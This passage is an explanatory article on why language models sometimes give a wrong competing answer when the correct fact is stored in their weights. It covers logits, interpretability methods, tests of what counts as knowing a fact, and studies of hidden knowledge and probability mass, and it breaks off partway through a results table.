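# When language models know a fact but give a competing answer

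## How a language model recalls a fact

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until it predicts well how a passage continues. The weights also come to store many facts during training, so a model can name the capital of France without looking it up. Models sometimes get such questions wrong, and the wrong answer is often closely related to the right one.

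Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers Sydney instead of Canberra. The model may never have learned the capital, in which case Sydney is a guess. Or the link from Australia to Canberra may be in the weights, and Canberra scores fairly high but Sydney scores higher. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, but the remedies differ. The first case calls for more training, and the second calls for a better way to retrieve the fact already stored in the weights.

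The example is an illustration, and an easy question for most models. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with only half a billion weights, answers Canberra in a sample that *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) reprints. Slips do happen. In *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has to name the city where the Sydney Opera House stands. Going through Australian cities, it writes that Sydney "is the capital", and it ends up placing the building in Petersham. (Sydney is the capital of New South Wales, so a generous reader could let the first part pass.)

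### From scores to a word

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum". Many experiments therefore score only the first token of an answer.

At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the logits are 5 for Sydney, 4 for Canberra and 3 for Melbourne, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, assuming each city is a single token and ignoring all other tokens.

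Something still has to pick a word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives Sydney every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and Canberra comes out about one time in four. A setting called temperature divides all the logits by the same number before softmax, which sharpens the distribution or flattens it:

| City | Logit | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
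|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 5 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Canberra | 4 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Melbourne | 3 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the three answers. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 10 from all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference that decides this question is Canberra's logit minus Sydney's, called the selection margin, which is −1 here. Raising Canberra's logit by a little more than 1, or lowering Sydney's by the same amount, would make the greedy answer correct. We therefore can't tell from the margin alone whether Canberra's logit is too low or Sydney's is too high.

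### Where the logits come from, and how to look inside

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes its input through a stack of layers. It keeps a vector, or list of numbers, at every token position. Each layer adds to this vector the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the output of an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. The vector that builds up is called the residual stream. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) studies Gemma-3-4B-it, in which the vector has 2,560 numbers and passes through 34 layers.

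After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The results, one per token, are the logits. Canberra's logit is high when the final vector points in the direction of Canberra's row. Because that vector is a sum, researchers can measure how much each component contributed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, count 1,057 components that write to the last position in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) and 32 MLPs. In a real model of that size, Canberra's logit of 4 would be the sum of about a thousand small contributions, some of them negative.

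Three tools do most of the work in this field.

The logit lens applies the unembedding after an earlier layer, such as layer 10, and lists the tokens that would score highest if the computation stopped there. It assumes that a middle layer already stores information in the format the output layer uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that this assumption may be false. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer and applies it before the unembedding.

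A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of a model's internal state. Researchers fit the weights using states recorded for many inputs whose labels they know. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) used probes on the output of attention heads in four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The probes identified which of five relations a sentence expressed about 90% of the time.

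Activation patching changes a model's computation by replacing one internal state with a state from another run. For example, researchers can save a state from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and paste it into the same place in a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the saved state carried enough of the difference between the two prompts to change the answer.

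The lens and the probe show what a researcher can read from a state, but the model may not use that information. Zahedi and colleagues studied questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, where "Texas" is readable both at the Dallas token and at the last position, just before the answer. Swapping in a different state at the city's token could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time, but the model did not use the readable "Texas" at the last position at all. Finding "Canberra" in a middle layer therefore suggests that it may play a part in the answer, but a researcher needs an intervention to confirm this.

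### Three steps, and several complications

Explanations of recall usually start from experiments by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) on two older models, GPT-2 (the 1.5-billion-parameter version) and GPT-J (6 billion). Their paper, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describes three steps. Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", early layers first add a wide range of information about the country to the state at the subject, "Australia". The relation, "capital of", then reaches the last position. Finally, attention in later layers uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's state.

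For the first step, Geva and colleagues read the top 50 tokens from the subject's state and measured the share that also occur in Wikipedia passages about that subject. This share rises to nearly half in the upper layers. For Iron Man, the top tokens include Marvel, Ultron and Stark. Switching off a run of early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

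They traced the other two steps by blocking the last position from attending to chosen words. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words in earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%, which is why the relation comes before extraction in the account. In 68% of the GPT-2 queries, at least one attention update to the last position had the final answer as its top token.

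At the moment of extraction, the answer's average rank in the subject token's hidden state was about 1,000. GPT-2 still went on to answer these questions correctly, so a similarly low rank for "Canberra" at the "Australia" token doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

Newer models also transfer information from the subject's position to the last position. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B-it a question about the capital of Russia and replaced the hidden state for Russia with the one for Japan. The model answered Tokyo when they made the replacement at any layer up to 21. From layer 22 on, it answered Moscow, because later positions had already received the information about Russia.

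In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) decomposed the logits of Pythia-2.8b on 106 prompts and found that several mechanisms contribute to extracting a fact, and that their outputs add up. Some attention heads attend to the subject and promote facts about it regardless of the question, so they promote "basketball" even when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. Others attend to the relation. When the prompt asks for a capital, they promote many capitals at once, whatever the country, and the late MLPs do much the same. The correct answer wins because it gets support from both the subject and the relation, but wrong answers get some support too. On the prompt that asks for the Colosseum's country, Italy ranked first, Albania second and Rome third.

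On the additive account, a competitor such as Sydney can score highly without any malfunction, because ordinary recall adds support to everything Australian and to many capital cities. Canberra gets both kinds of support, so it should win. Sydney can still beat it if the link between Australia and Sydney is strong enough to make up for the support Sydney doesn't get as a capital, or if both contributions to Canberra's score are weak.

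Work from 2025 and 2026 has kept the outline of the three steps and made the first one much less tidy. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the older experiments across 17 models. Early MLPs matter most in the GPT and Llama families, as before, but in Qwen-based models early attention layers matter more. (One of their tests failed to show this, and they put that down to the test not suppressing attention enough.)

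In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that a subject has to pass through before the model can answer. The set averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, often with gaps between them, so we shouldn't expect to find a single place where Canberra is stored. For roughly four facts in five, they also found a second, deeper route that works when they disable the first. It is unknown whether the model ever uses this second route in normal operation.

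*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival view of how facts are stored. In its toy setting, a one-layer transformer learns random facts. The subject's embedding (the vector that the model starts from) already contains all the subject's attributes mixed together, and the MLP only selects among them. The same MLP still works on entirely new facts when it is frozen. Real models may or may not do this.

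### What the interference explanation has to show

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions the model gets right. Geva and colleagues, Choe and colleagues, and Hochman and colleagues kept only correctly answered prompts, and Chughtai and colleagues required the right answer to be among the model's top ten predictions. This is a sensible way to study recall, but it provides little evidence about how recall fails.

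Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) come closest to measuring the Sydney case in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*. They collected 42 questions about capitals where the tempting wrong answer is the largest city, such as Chicago for Illinois, and 20 where the wrong answer is not tempting, such as Marseilles for France. They used the logit lens to compare the scores of the capital and the wrong answer at every layer, in 18 models from 124 million to 405 billion parameters. On the tempting questions, the smallest model, GPT-2, scored the largest city higher on average at every layer, while Llama-3.1 405B scored the capital higher at every layer. OLMo-2 13B scored the largest city higher in its middle layers and the capital higher in later ones. On the other 20 questions, all three models scored the capital higher throughout.

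Hu and colleagues describe the pattern as a sign of competitor interference, and it does look like two candidates competing. But the lens evidence is only observational, since nobody suppressed Chicago to see whether Springfield would then lead from the start. Far less is also written about Springfield than about Paris, so weak support for the right answer could produce much the same curve.

Saying that a model answered Sydney instead of Canberra because of interference involves four claims, each of which depends on the one before. The first is that the model has encoded the fact, meaning that it can reproduce it in at least one context resembling its training text. The second is that the model can reach the answer from this particular question, which it may be unable to do even if it has encoded the fact. The circuit that Chughtai and colleagues describe runs only from subject to attribute,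 and they suggest that this is why training on "A is B" often doesn't help a model answer a question that starts from B.

Most of the dispute is over the third claim, that a particular rival keeps the model from giving the correct answer. Interference in this sense is a failure that would go away, or become rarer, if the rival association were absent or weaker. Someone who blames weak support for the correct answer can accept the first two claims without accepting the third. In the worked example, Canberra's logit is 4, and removing Sydney leaves Canberra on top. If Canberra's logit were 1, removing Sydney would put Melbourne on top instead, so Sydney would be a poor explanation for the failure.

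The fourth claim, that the model gives the rival answer with confidence, doesn't follow from the other three. A probability of 0.67 for Sydney is not very confident, since a third of the samples would name another city. For Sydney to reach 0.95 against the same two alternatives, its lead over Canberra would have to grow from 1 to about 3.3, leaving Canberra with less than 4% of the probability. As confidence in the error increases, the output shows less trace of the right answer, so the case that the model knows it has to rest more on evidence from inside the network.

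## What it means to know a fact without saying it

If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, claiming that it knows the correct answer requires a test of knowledge it can pass despite that mistake. Researchers use four tests, crediting a model with a fact if it gives the right answer under at least one prompt, gives it consistently, picks it from a list of options, or scores it above wrong answers. The tests often give different results, and a model can pass some of them without having anything most people would call knowledge.

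### Right at least once

Much of the early work used the most generous test. A researcher takes a fact from a database, writes it as a sentence without its last word, and credits the model with knowing the fact if it fills in the right word. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) note in *Defining Knowledge* that one successful wording is enough. A model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin passes even if it answers Hamburg when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany".

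A model also passes if it guesses correctly, but philosophers have long held that a lucky guess isn't knowledge. Crispin Sartwell argues that a guess isn't even a belief, because a belief has to fit with other beliefs. On the more traditional view, a guess isn't knowledge because nothing justifies it.

Clues in the question are a bigger problem than luck. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where she was born, or it may have guessed from the sound of her name. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 facts from the CounterFact collection that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They judged that 510 of the answers probably rest on such shortcuts, and that 365 concern subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. The middle-layer MLPs matter most in exact recall, as earlier work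 had found, but the late MLPs at the last position play a critical part in guesses and shortcuts. Geva and colleagues also drew their prompts from CounterFact, so some of the evidence for the three-step account of recall may come from answers that the model did not recall.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) used the generous test to sort errors. They took trivia questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B got wrong and asked them again with 30 paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings. If any combination produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. When no combination works, they label the error expressed uncertainty if the model expresses doubt at least once,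 and a confabulation if it never does. With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors in their question set were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations.

These labels are fairly stable. Labels from about ten paraphrases largely match those from all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Across decoding settings, Llama worded its answer identically only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time. Still, 18–24% of confabulations became semantic illusions as Kim and colleagues added paraphrases. The reverse can't happen, because further paraphrases don't undo a right answer the model has already given. The share of confabulations is therefore an upper bound on the share of facts that no prompt can elicit. Instructions affect the labels even more than paraphrases do. When the researchers invited the model to say "I don't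 know", confabulations fell from 36% of the errors to 4%, and most of the rest became expressed uncertainty.

A stable label can still be wrong about whether a model knows a fact. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer and guesses right 1% of the time. In ten independent tries, it would have about a 10% chance of giving the right answer at least once. In 450 tries (30 × 3 × 5), the chance would be about 99%. Real tries are far from independent, since a model tends to repeat its guess, so the true figures are lower. But each extra way of asking still gives the model another chance to guess right, and a high kappa doesn't rule this out. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases don't make the right answer more probable, which addresses accidental hints but not lucky guesses.

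### Right every time

A stricter test would require the model to give the right answer however the question is phrased. Most semantic illusions fail this test by a wide margin. For the median illusion, Gemma answered 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%, or about five and four in 30. Those rates are probably too high to be luck, at least where there are thousands of possible answers, but they are far from consistent. Whether the model knows such a fact therefore depends on which of the two tests one uses.

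Requiring a model to give consistent answers across paraphrases rules out most lucky guesses, but not shortcuts. For example, a model can infer from a Korean-sounding name that someone comes from Korea, however the question is phrased. To collect examples of shortcuts, Saynova and colleagues asked models about nonexistent people with generated names. They kept an answer only if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases, and still ended up with 1,868 invented facts for GPT-2 XL and about 2,000 for each of two Llama 2 models.

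A definition of knowledge can also require consistency with related facts. Fierro and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. On a strict reading of Sartwell's definition, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals, because its other answers imply that they aren't. Many people would fail the same test. On a looser definition, which the researchers take from J. L. Austin, the model does know it, because the belief only has to lead to correct predictions most of the time.

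Experts don't agree on a definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Of the computer scientists, 34% said that today's language models know things, compared with 11% of the philosophers. A majority of each group liked a definition that requires the belief to come from aiming at the truth, but how to test a model for that is an open question.

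### Right when given options

Multiple-choice questions are easier to mark, and a model may recognise an answer that it can't produce. But *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can also choose correctly without knowing the fact. The researchers wrote questions about events after the March 2025 release of OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They put each question to the 7-, 13- and 32-billion-parameter versions without options, 11 times per model, and kept only the questions that no model ever got right. When they offered options, the models picked the right one 33–44% of the time.

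A model can't have learned these facts, so its score must come from elimination, plausibility and luck. The models also gave their most common answer in 71–80% of repeated samples, which is another reason not to treat consistency as strong evidence of knowledge.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, dropped the idea of judging a model by the one answer it happens to give. They look at how it scores a whole set of candidates. For a question *q*, let *A* be the set of correct answers in any wording ("NYC", "New York City") and *W* the set of plausible wrong answers of the same type. A scoring method *S* gives every candidate a number. Pair each correct answer with each wrong one, and count how often the correct answer scores higher:

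K(*q*) = (number of pairs with *S*(correct) > *S*(wrong)) ÷ (|*A*| × |*W*|)

K for a fact is the average of K(*q*) over all phrasings of the question. K* is 1 if every correct answer ranks above every wrong one under every phrasing (K = 1), and 0 otherwise.

In the Australian example, Canberra's logit of 4 lies between Sydney's 5 and Melbourne's 3. Canberra has the higher logit in one of the two pairs, so K is 0.5 and K* is 0. If the list had 100 wrong cities and only Sydney's logit were higher than Canberra's, K would rise to 0.99, but K* would stay at 0 and the greedy answer would still be wrong. A single strong competitor barely lowers K, so average K can be high even when many greedy answers are wrong.

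Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge by comparing K under two kinds of scoring method. External scores may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while internal scores may use anything the model computes along the way, such as hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every possible external score, by more than chance would explain.

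They tried three external scores. One is the probability that the model generates the answer, which is the product of the answer's token probabilities. Another adjusts this product for the answer's length. For the third, P(True), they show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and take the probability of a yes. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has read the question and the answer. Here are all four scores for Gemma-2-9B on the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?". The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

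| Candidate | Correct? | Probability | Length-adjusted | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

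Two correct and four wrong candidates make eight pairs. By plain probability, "Volvo" beats every wrong candidate except "BMW", for three wins, and "Volvo Buses" beats none. By P(True), "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", and a tie counts as a loss. Only the probe gets all eight pairs right. Its scores are low enough that a cut-off at one half would reject all six candidates, including both correct ones, but K measures only their order.

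### How much knowledge is hidden

For the full study, Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions on four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. They picked relations with one clear answer that is hard to guess, so they left out capitals, of which there are only about 200. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers per question, and another language model marked them. On 64% of the questions, the model never produced the reference answer, so the researchers added it by hand.

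The probe had a higher average K than any external score for all three models on all four relations. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at checking an answer than at producing it.

On 56% of the questions, all the sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 samples. This figure fell to 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues counted only the cases where no correct answer in any wording had come up and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

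If the probe can tell right answers from wrong ones, it should also help the model to answer. The researchers let each scoring method choose among the sampled answers:

| How the answer is chosen | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Most probable sampled answer | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Probe | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
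| Probe, reference answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Any correct answer in the pool | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

The probe's gain over greedy decoding is two and a half percentage points, or 12% in relative terms. Gemma has the largest gap in K but the smallest gain, one percentage point. A high K means that right answers rank above most wrong ones, but the probe chooses correctly only when it ranks a right answer first, which it seldom does for Gemma. The bottom row shows the generous test from before, which counts every question that the model got right at least once. The models pass that test on 44% of questions. The probe misses many of these right answers, and Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of them were guesses.

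### Does a good ranking mean the model knows?

The probe is unlikely to have learned the facts from its training data, which consisted of answers marked right or wrong. The researchers removed test questions from the training set, and for marriages they made sure that nobody in a training question was the answer to a test question. A weighted sum fitted to facts about other people has no way of storing who married whom. Training on 1,000 questions also worked about as well as training on 2,000.

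The probe could, however, have learned only to recognise probable answers. In training, the right answer was always the model's own greedy answer and the wrong one was sampled at high temperature, so the right answer was usually also the more probable one. But a probe that had learned only this would rank candidates much as the generation probability does, and would rarely rank first an answer that the model failed to produce in 1,000 samples. The 9% of cases where the probe did so are good evidence against this explanation.

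Plausibility is harder to rule out. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, trained probes to tell whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Their score is the chance that a valid conclusion outranks an invalid one, which is K computed across questions instead of within one. The probe on Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.96 with the premises in the prompt and 0.82 without them, when it could rely only on how believable the conclusion sounded. In the Volvo study, the reference answer is always a real company or person, and some of the model's wrong guesses may be invented names. If so, the probe could favour the reference answer regardless of the question. Scoring the candidates with the question removed would show how much of the gap this explains.

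Ye and colleagues offer a partial reply. If probes relied on plausibility, they should also work on facts the model never saw. In OLMo 2, linear probes scored 71–83% on facts from the training data and only 51–64% on later events. But the later questions were all ones the models had failed every time, so the selection had already excluded cases where the plausible answer was right. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the probe on the largest model also reached 70% on one of the two sets of unseen questions.

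Another doubt is that knowledge is hidden, by definition, only if the internal score beats every possible external score, and Gekhman and colleagues tried three. The gap is small for Llama largely because P(True) works well on that model, so a better external score might shrink the gap for Gemma too.

In the logic experiments, Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 questions, though the correct answer to half of them was NO. Yet the difference between its YES and NO logits ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 89% of the time. The logits were so biased towards YES that the greedy answer never changed, and moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's lead over the logits shrank to 0.008. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what is called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits.

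For factual recall, that conclusion goes too far. A misplaced cut-off can't explain a gap in K, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order. P(True) is already a score of this kind, based on the difference between two answer logits, and the probe beat it in every comparison. However, the wording of the P(True) prompt may be a weakness. Gekhman and colleagues had the model reply with the letter A for correct and B for incorrect. When Villuri and colleagues used arbitrary letters in place of words, the ranking in a 4-billion-parameter model almost completely reversed under one order of the options. P(True) can't have been affected that badly, since it was the best of the external scores, but asking for "yes" or "no" might have improved it.

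Surface features are less of a worry in the Volvo study than in other probing studies because the candidate answers are short names. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe given four sampled answers to each of 39 questions picked a right answer for 34 of them, while a selector that used only surface features, such as length and whether the answer was finished, did so for 35. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, criticize probing studies for often relying on unrealistic synthetic statements, but the models in the Volvo study produced the wrong candidates themselves.

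The definition of K averages over all phrasings of a question, but the study used only one to save computation, so "never in 1,000 samples" means never in 1,000 samples of the same prompt. Kim and colleagues found that a substantial share of errors go away under some rewording, and some of the 9% might too. If so, that would confirm that the model has the knowledge and show that it is less deeply hidden.

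The probe also has an advantage over the model, because it reads a hidden state from a run in which the candidate answer is already in the text. In that run, the model can work from "Volvo Buses" back to the B58 as well as forwards from the question. When it has to answer, it sees only the question. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, where a person recognises the word at once but can't produce it. A top rank from the probe is decent evidence that the weights link the two names, but little evidence of whether "Volvo Buses" had any support while the model was writing "BMW". Finding that out requires looking at the states that produced the wrong answer.

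## Where the correct answer sits when the model is wrong

The simplest evidence about a wrong answer is the output distribution the model picked it from. If a model writes "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, researchers can look up the probability it gave "Canberra" at the same point. They report the correct answer's rank, its total probability or how often it appears in repeated samples. These measures can give very different results, and papers often treat one as if it were another.

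### Rank, mass and frequency

Rank is the correct token's position in a list of all tokens, sorted from highest logit to lowest. In the running example, Canberra ranks second and has a probability of 0.24. If Sydney's logit were 12 instead of 5, Canberra would still rank second, but its probability would be 0.0003. A token can therefore rank near the top and still have a very low probability. Rank does limit how high the probability can be, though. A token at rank 1,000 can't have a probability above 0.001, because 999 other tokens each have at least as much.

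Mass is the total probability of all the tokens that could begin the correct answer. Most answers can be worded in several ways, and each wording may rank below a wrong answer even when the wordings' combined probability is higher.

Frequency is how often the correct answer comes up when the model answers the same question many times. It depends on the whole answer, since a model that gets the first token right can still get the second one wrong. It also depends on the sampling settings. If the correct answer has a probability of 3% at temperature 1 and its only rival has 97%, the correct answer comes up only about once in 1,000 tries at temperature 0.5. Many experiments use top-p sampling, which keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as it takes to reach a total probability such as 95%. A token outside that group never comes up, however many samples the researcher draws.

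### What zero hits can prove

Suppose each sample is right with probability *p*. The chance of at least one right answer in *k* independent samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Averaged over questions, this is the standard measure pass@k, which *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses to compare models before and after training. The chance of no right answer at all is (1 − *p*)^*k*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest *p* that zero hits leave open at the usual 95% confidence level:

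*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

The upper bound on an unseen answer's probability is about 14% for 20 samples, 3% for 100 and 0.3% for 1,000. For large *k*, it is close to 3 divided by *k*. The bound never reaches zero, so no number of samples can show that an answer is absent. A researcher who draws 20 answers without seeing Canberra has shown very little, because the model could be giving it one time in eight. The answers that Gekhman and colleagues never saw in 1,000 attempts are much rarer, but 0.3% is still nearly 400 times what each token would get if probability were spread equally over a vocabulary of 128,000.

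The bound also applies only to the prompt and settings that produced the samples. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) let Llama-3.1-8B reason in writing before answering questions it had previously answered wrongly. For 59% of these questions, at least one of 16 attempts was right.

Drawing more samples brings back the problem of lucky guesses. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as *k* grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of questions on which the model has a nonzero chance of success. Softmax gives every token some probability, so without top-p sampling that would be every question. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 samples because larger numbers reward repeated guessing. Both papers study reasoning problems, but the same arithmetic applies to facts.

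### Counting the top candidates

Lucky guesses also inflate counts based on rank, such as Hits@k, which measures how often the correct answer is among the *k* tokens with the highest logits. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*. In their opening example, a model asked for the capital of Washington state answers Seattle but also gives Olympia a high probability. On DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia, they report that LLaMA3-8B scores 17.2% when only the top token is counted and 57.9% when more are included. They conclude that models store much more than they express.

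The main text gives *k* = 5 for the second figure, but the appendix has lower numbers for that *k*. These are its results for LLaMA3-8B on DBpedia, by how popular the subject of the question is:

| Candidates counted | Popular | Middling | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.3% | 42.4% | 36.9% |
| 10 | 61.3% | 55.6% | 49.5% |
| 50 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 76.6% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 88.1% | 87.1% |

No average of the figures in the first row can reach 57.9%, which is within the range for ten candidates. The closest five-candidate figure in the appendix is 57.8%, for the 70-billion-parameter model. According to the appendix, the top five candidates contain a hit for between a third and a half of the questions.

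The test for a hit is also lenient. Tao and colleagues count a token as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer, so "Canada" would count as a hit for Canberra. If each candidate had a 2% chance of matching by accident, five candidates would produce a hit about 10% of the time, and a hundred would do so 87% of the time, the same as the figure for rare subjects in the last row. The 2% is invented, and nobody has measured the true rate, but the example shows that a low rate of accidental matching would be enough to explain the results for large *k*.

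The top-five results are less likely to be accidents of spelling, but many could still come from informed guessing. A model that can only narrow the answer to an Australian city could list the ten largest, which include Canberra. Tao and colleagues report no baseline for guessing. Checking each question's candidates against the answers to other questions of the same kind could provide one.

Comparing popular and rare subjects doesn't show whether the model knows the facts it gets wrong, either. LLaMA3-8B correctly answers 9.8% of questions about popular subjects and 5.1% of those about rare ones, yet its Hits@100 is barely lower for rare subjects. Tao and colleagues infer that the model retains rare facts but fails to express them. Accidental matches would also keep Hits@100 nearly constant, since they don't depend on whether the model has learned the fact.

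### Losing to "unsure"

Part of the jump from one candidate to five comes from "unsure" outranking the correct answer, rather than from rival facts. The prompt in this study instructs the model to say "unsure" if it doesn't know, and gives two worked examples: the capital of China, answered "Beijing", and the capital of an invented country, Wernythedia, answered "unsure". This makes the first token of "unsure" a candidate on every question. It ranks first if it is more probable than any single answer, which is easy when the model has spread its probability over many names. If Olympia has 0.20, Seattle 0.15 and "unsure" 0.25, the model abstains even though Olympia is its most probable answer to the question.

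More than half of LLaMA3-8B's replies on DBpedia were "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative. Tao and colleagues removed uninformative tokens from the candidates, took the most probable remaining token and let the model continue from there. LLaMA3-8B's accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% on popular subjects and from 5.1% to 7.6% on rare ones. The largest gain on DBpedia was for LLaMA3-70B, from 11.2% to 23.0% on popular subjects, while Mistral-7B gained almost nothing. The prompt therefore hides some correct answers, but LLaMA3-8B's gain is small compared with the jump in Hits@k. The filter tries only one candidate per question, so a better way of choosing might recover more.

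### Half the probability and still wrong

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, use mass instead of rank. They define the semantic probability mass of an answer *c* at step *t* as

P_mass(*t*; *c*) = Σ P(*v* | *Q*, *y*_<*t*), summed over all tokens *v* in *S_c*

*Q* is the question, *y*_<*t* is the text the model has written so far, and *S_c* is the set of tokens that can begin some wording of the answer. The researchers build this set from the accepted names in the question's dataset, with and without capitals and with and without a leading space. The set usually has 12 to 20 tokens. For short answers, they measure the mass at the first token of the reply.

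In the main example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, and a small remainder brings the total mass of the correct wordings to 0.501. At temperature 1, about half of all samples would therefore begin with a correct token. Greedy decoding picks "Mos", the beginning of "Moscow", because it is the most probable single token at 0.312. "Saint" ranks second, and its selection margin against "Mos" is ln(0.244/0.312), or about −0.25. If the probabilities of the correct wordings were added together, the margin would be about +0.47.

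Different wordings of a correct answer can split its probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this for multiple-choice questions, where "PC" can take probability away from "computer" even though both are right. But the split isn't always what causes the error, as *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out.

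Yeom and colleagues asked each model 3,000 questions from two standard sets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. They call an error a commitment failure if the correct answer has a mass of at least 0.2. In nine instruction-tuned models (models that have had further training to follow instructions), 16% to 47% of errors meet this condition. Here are six of the nine:

| Model | Errors | Mass of 0.2 or more | Of these, first token also wrong (share of all errors) |
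|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
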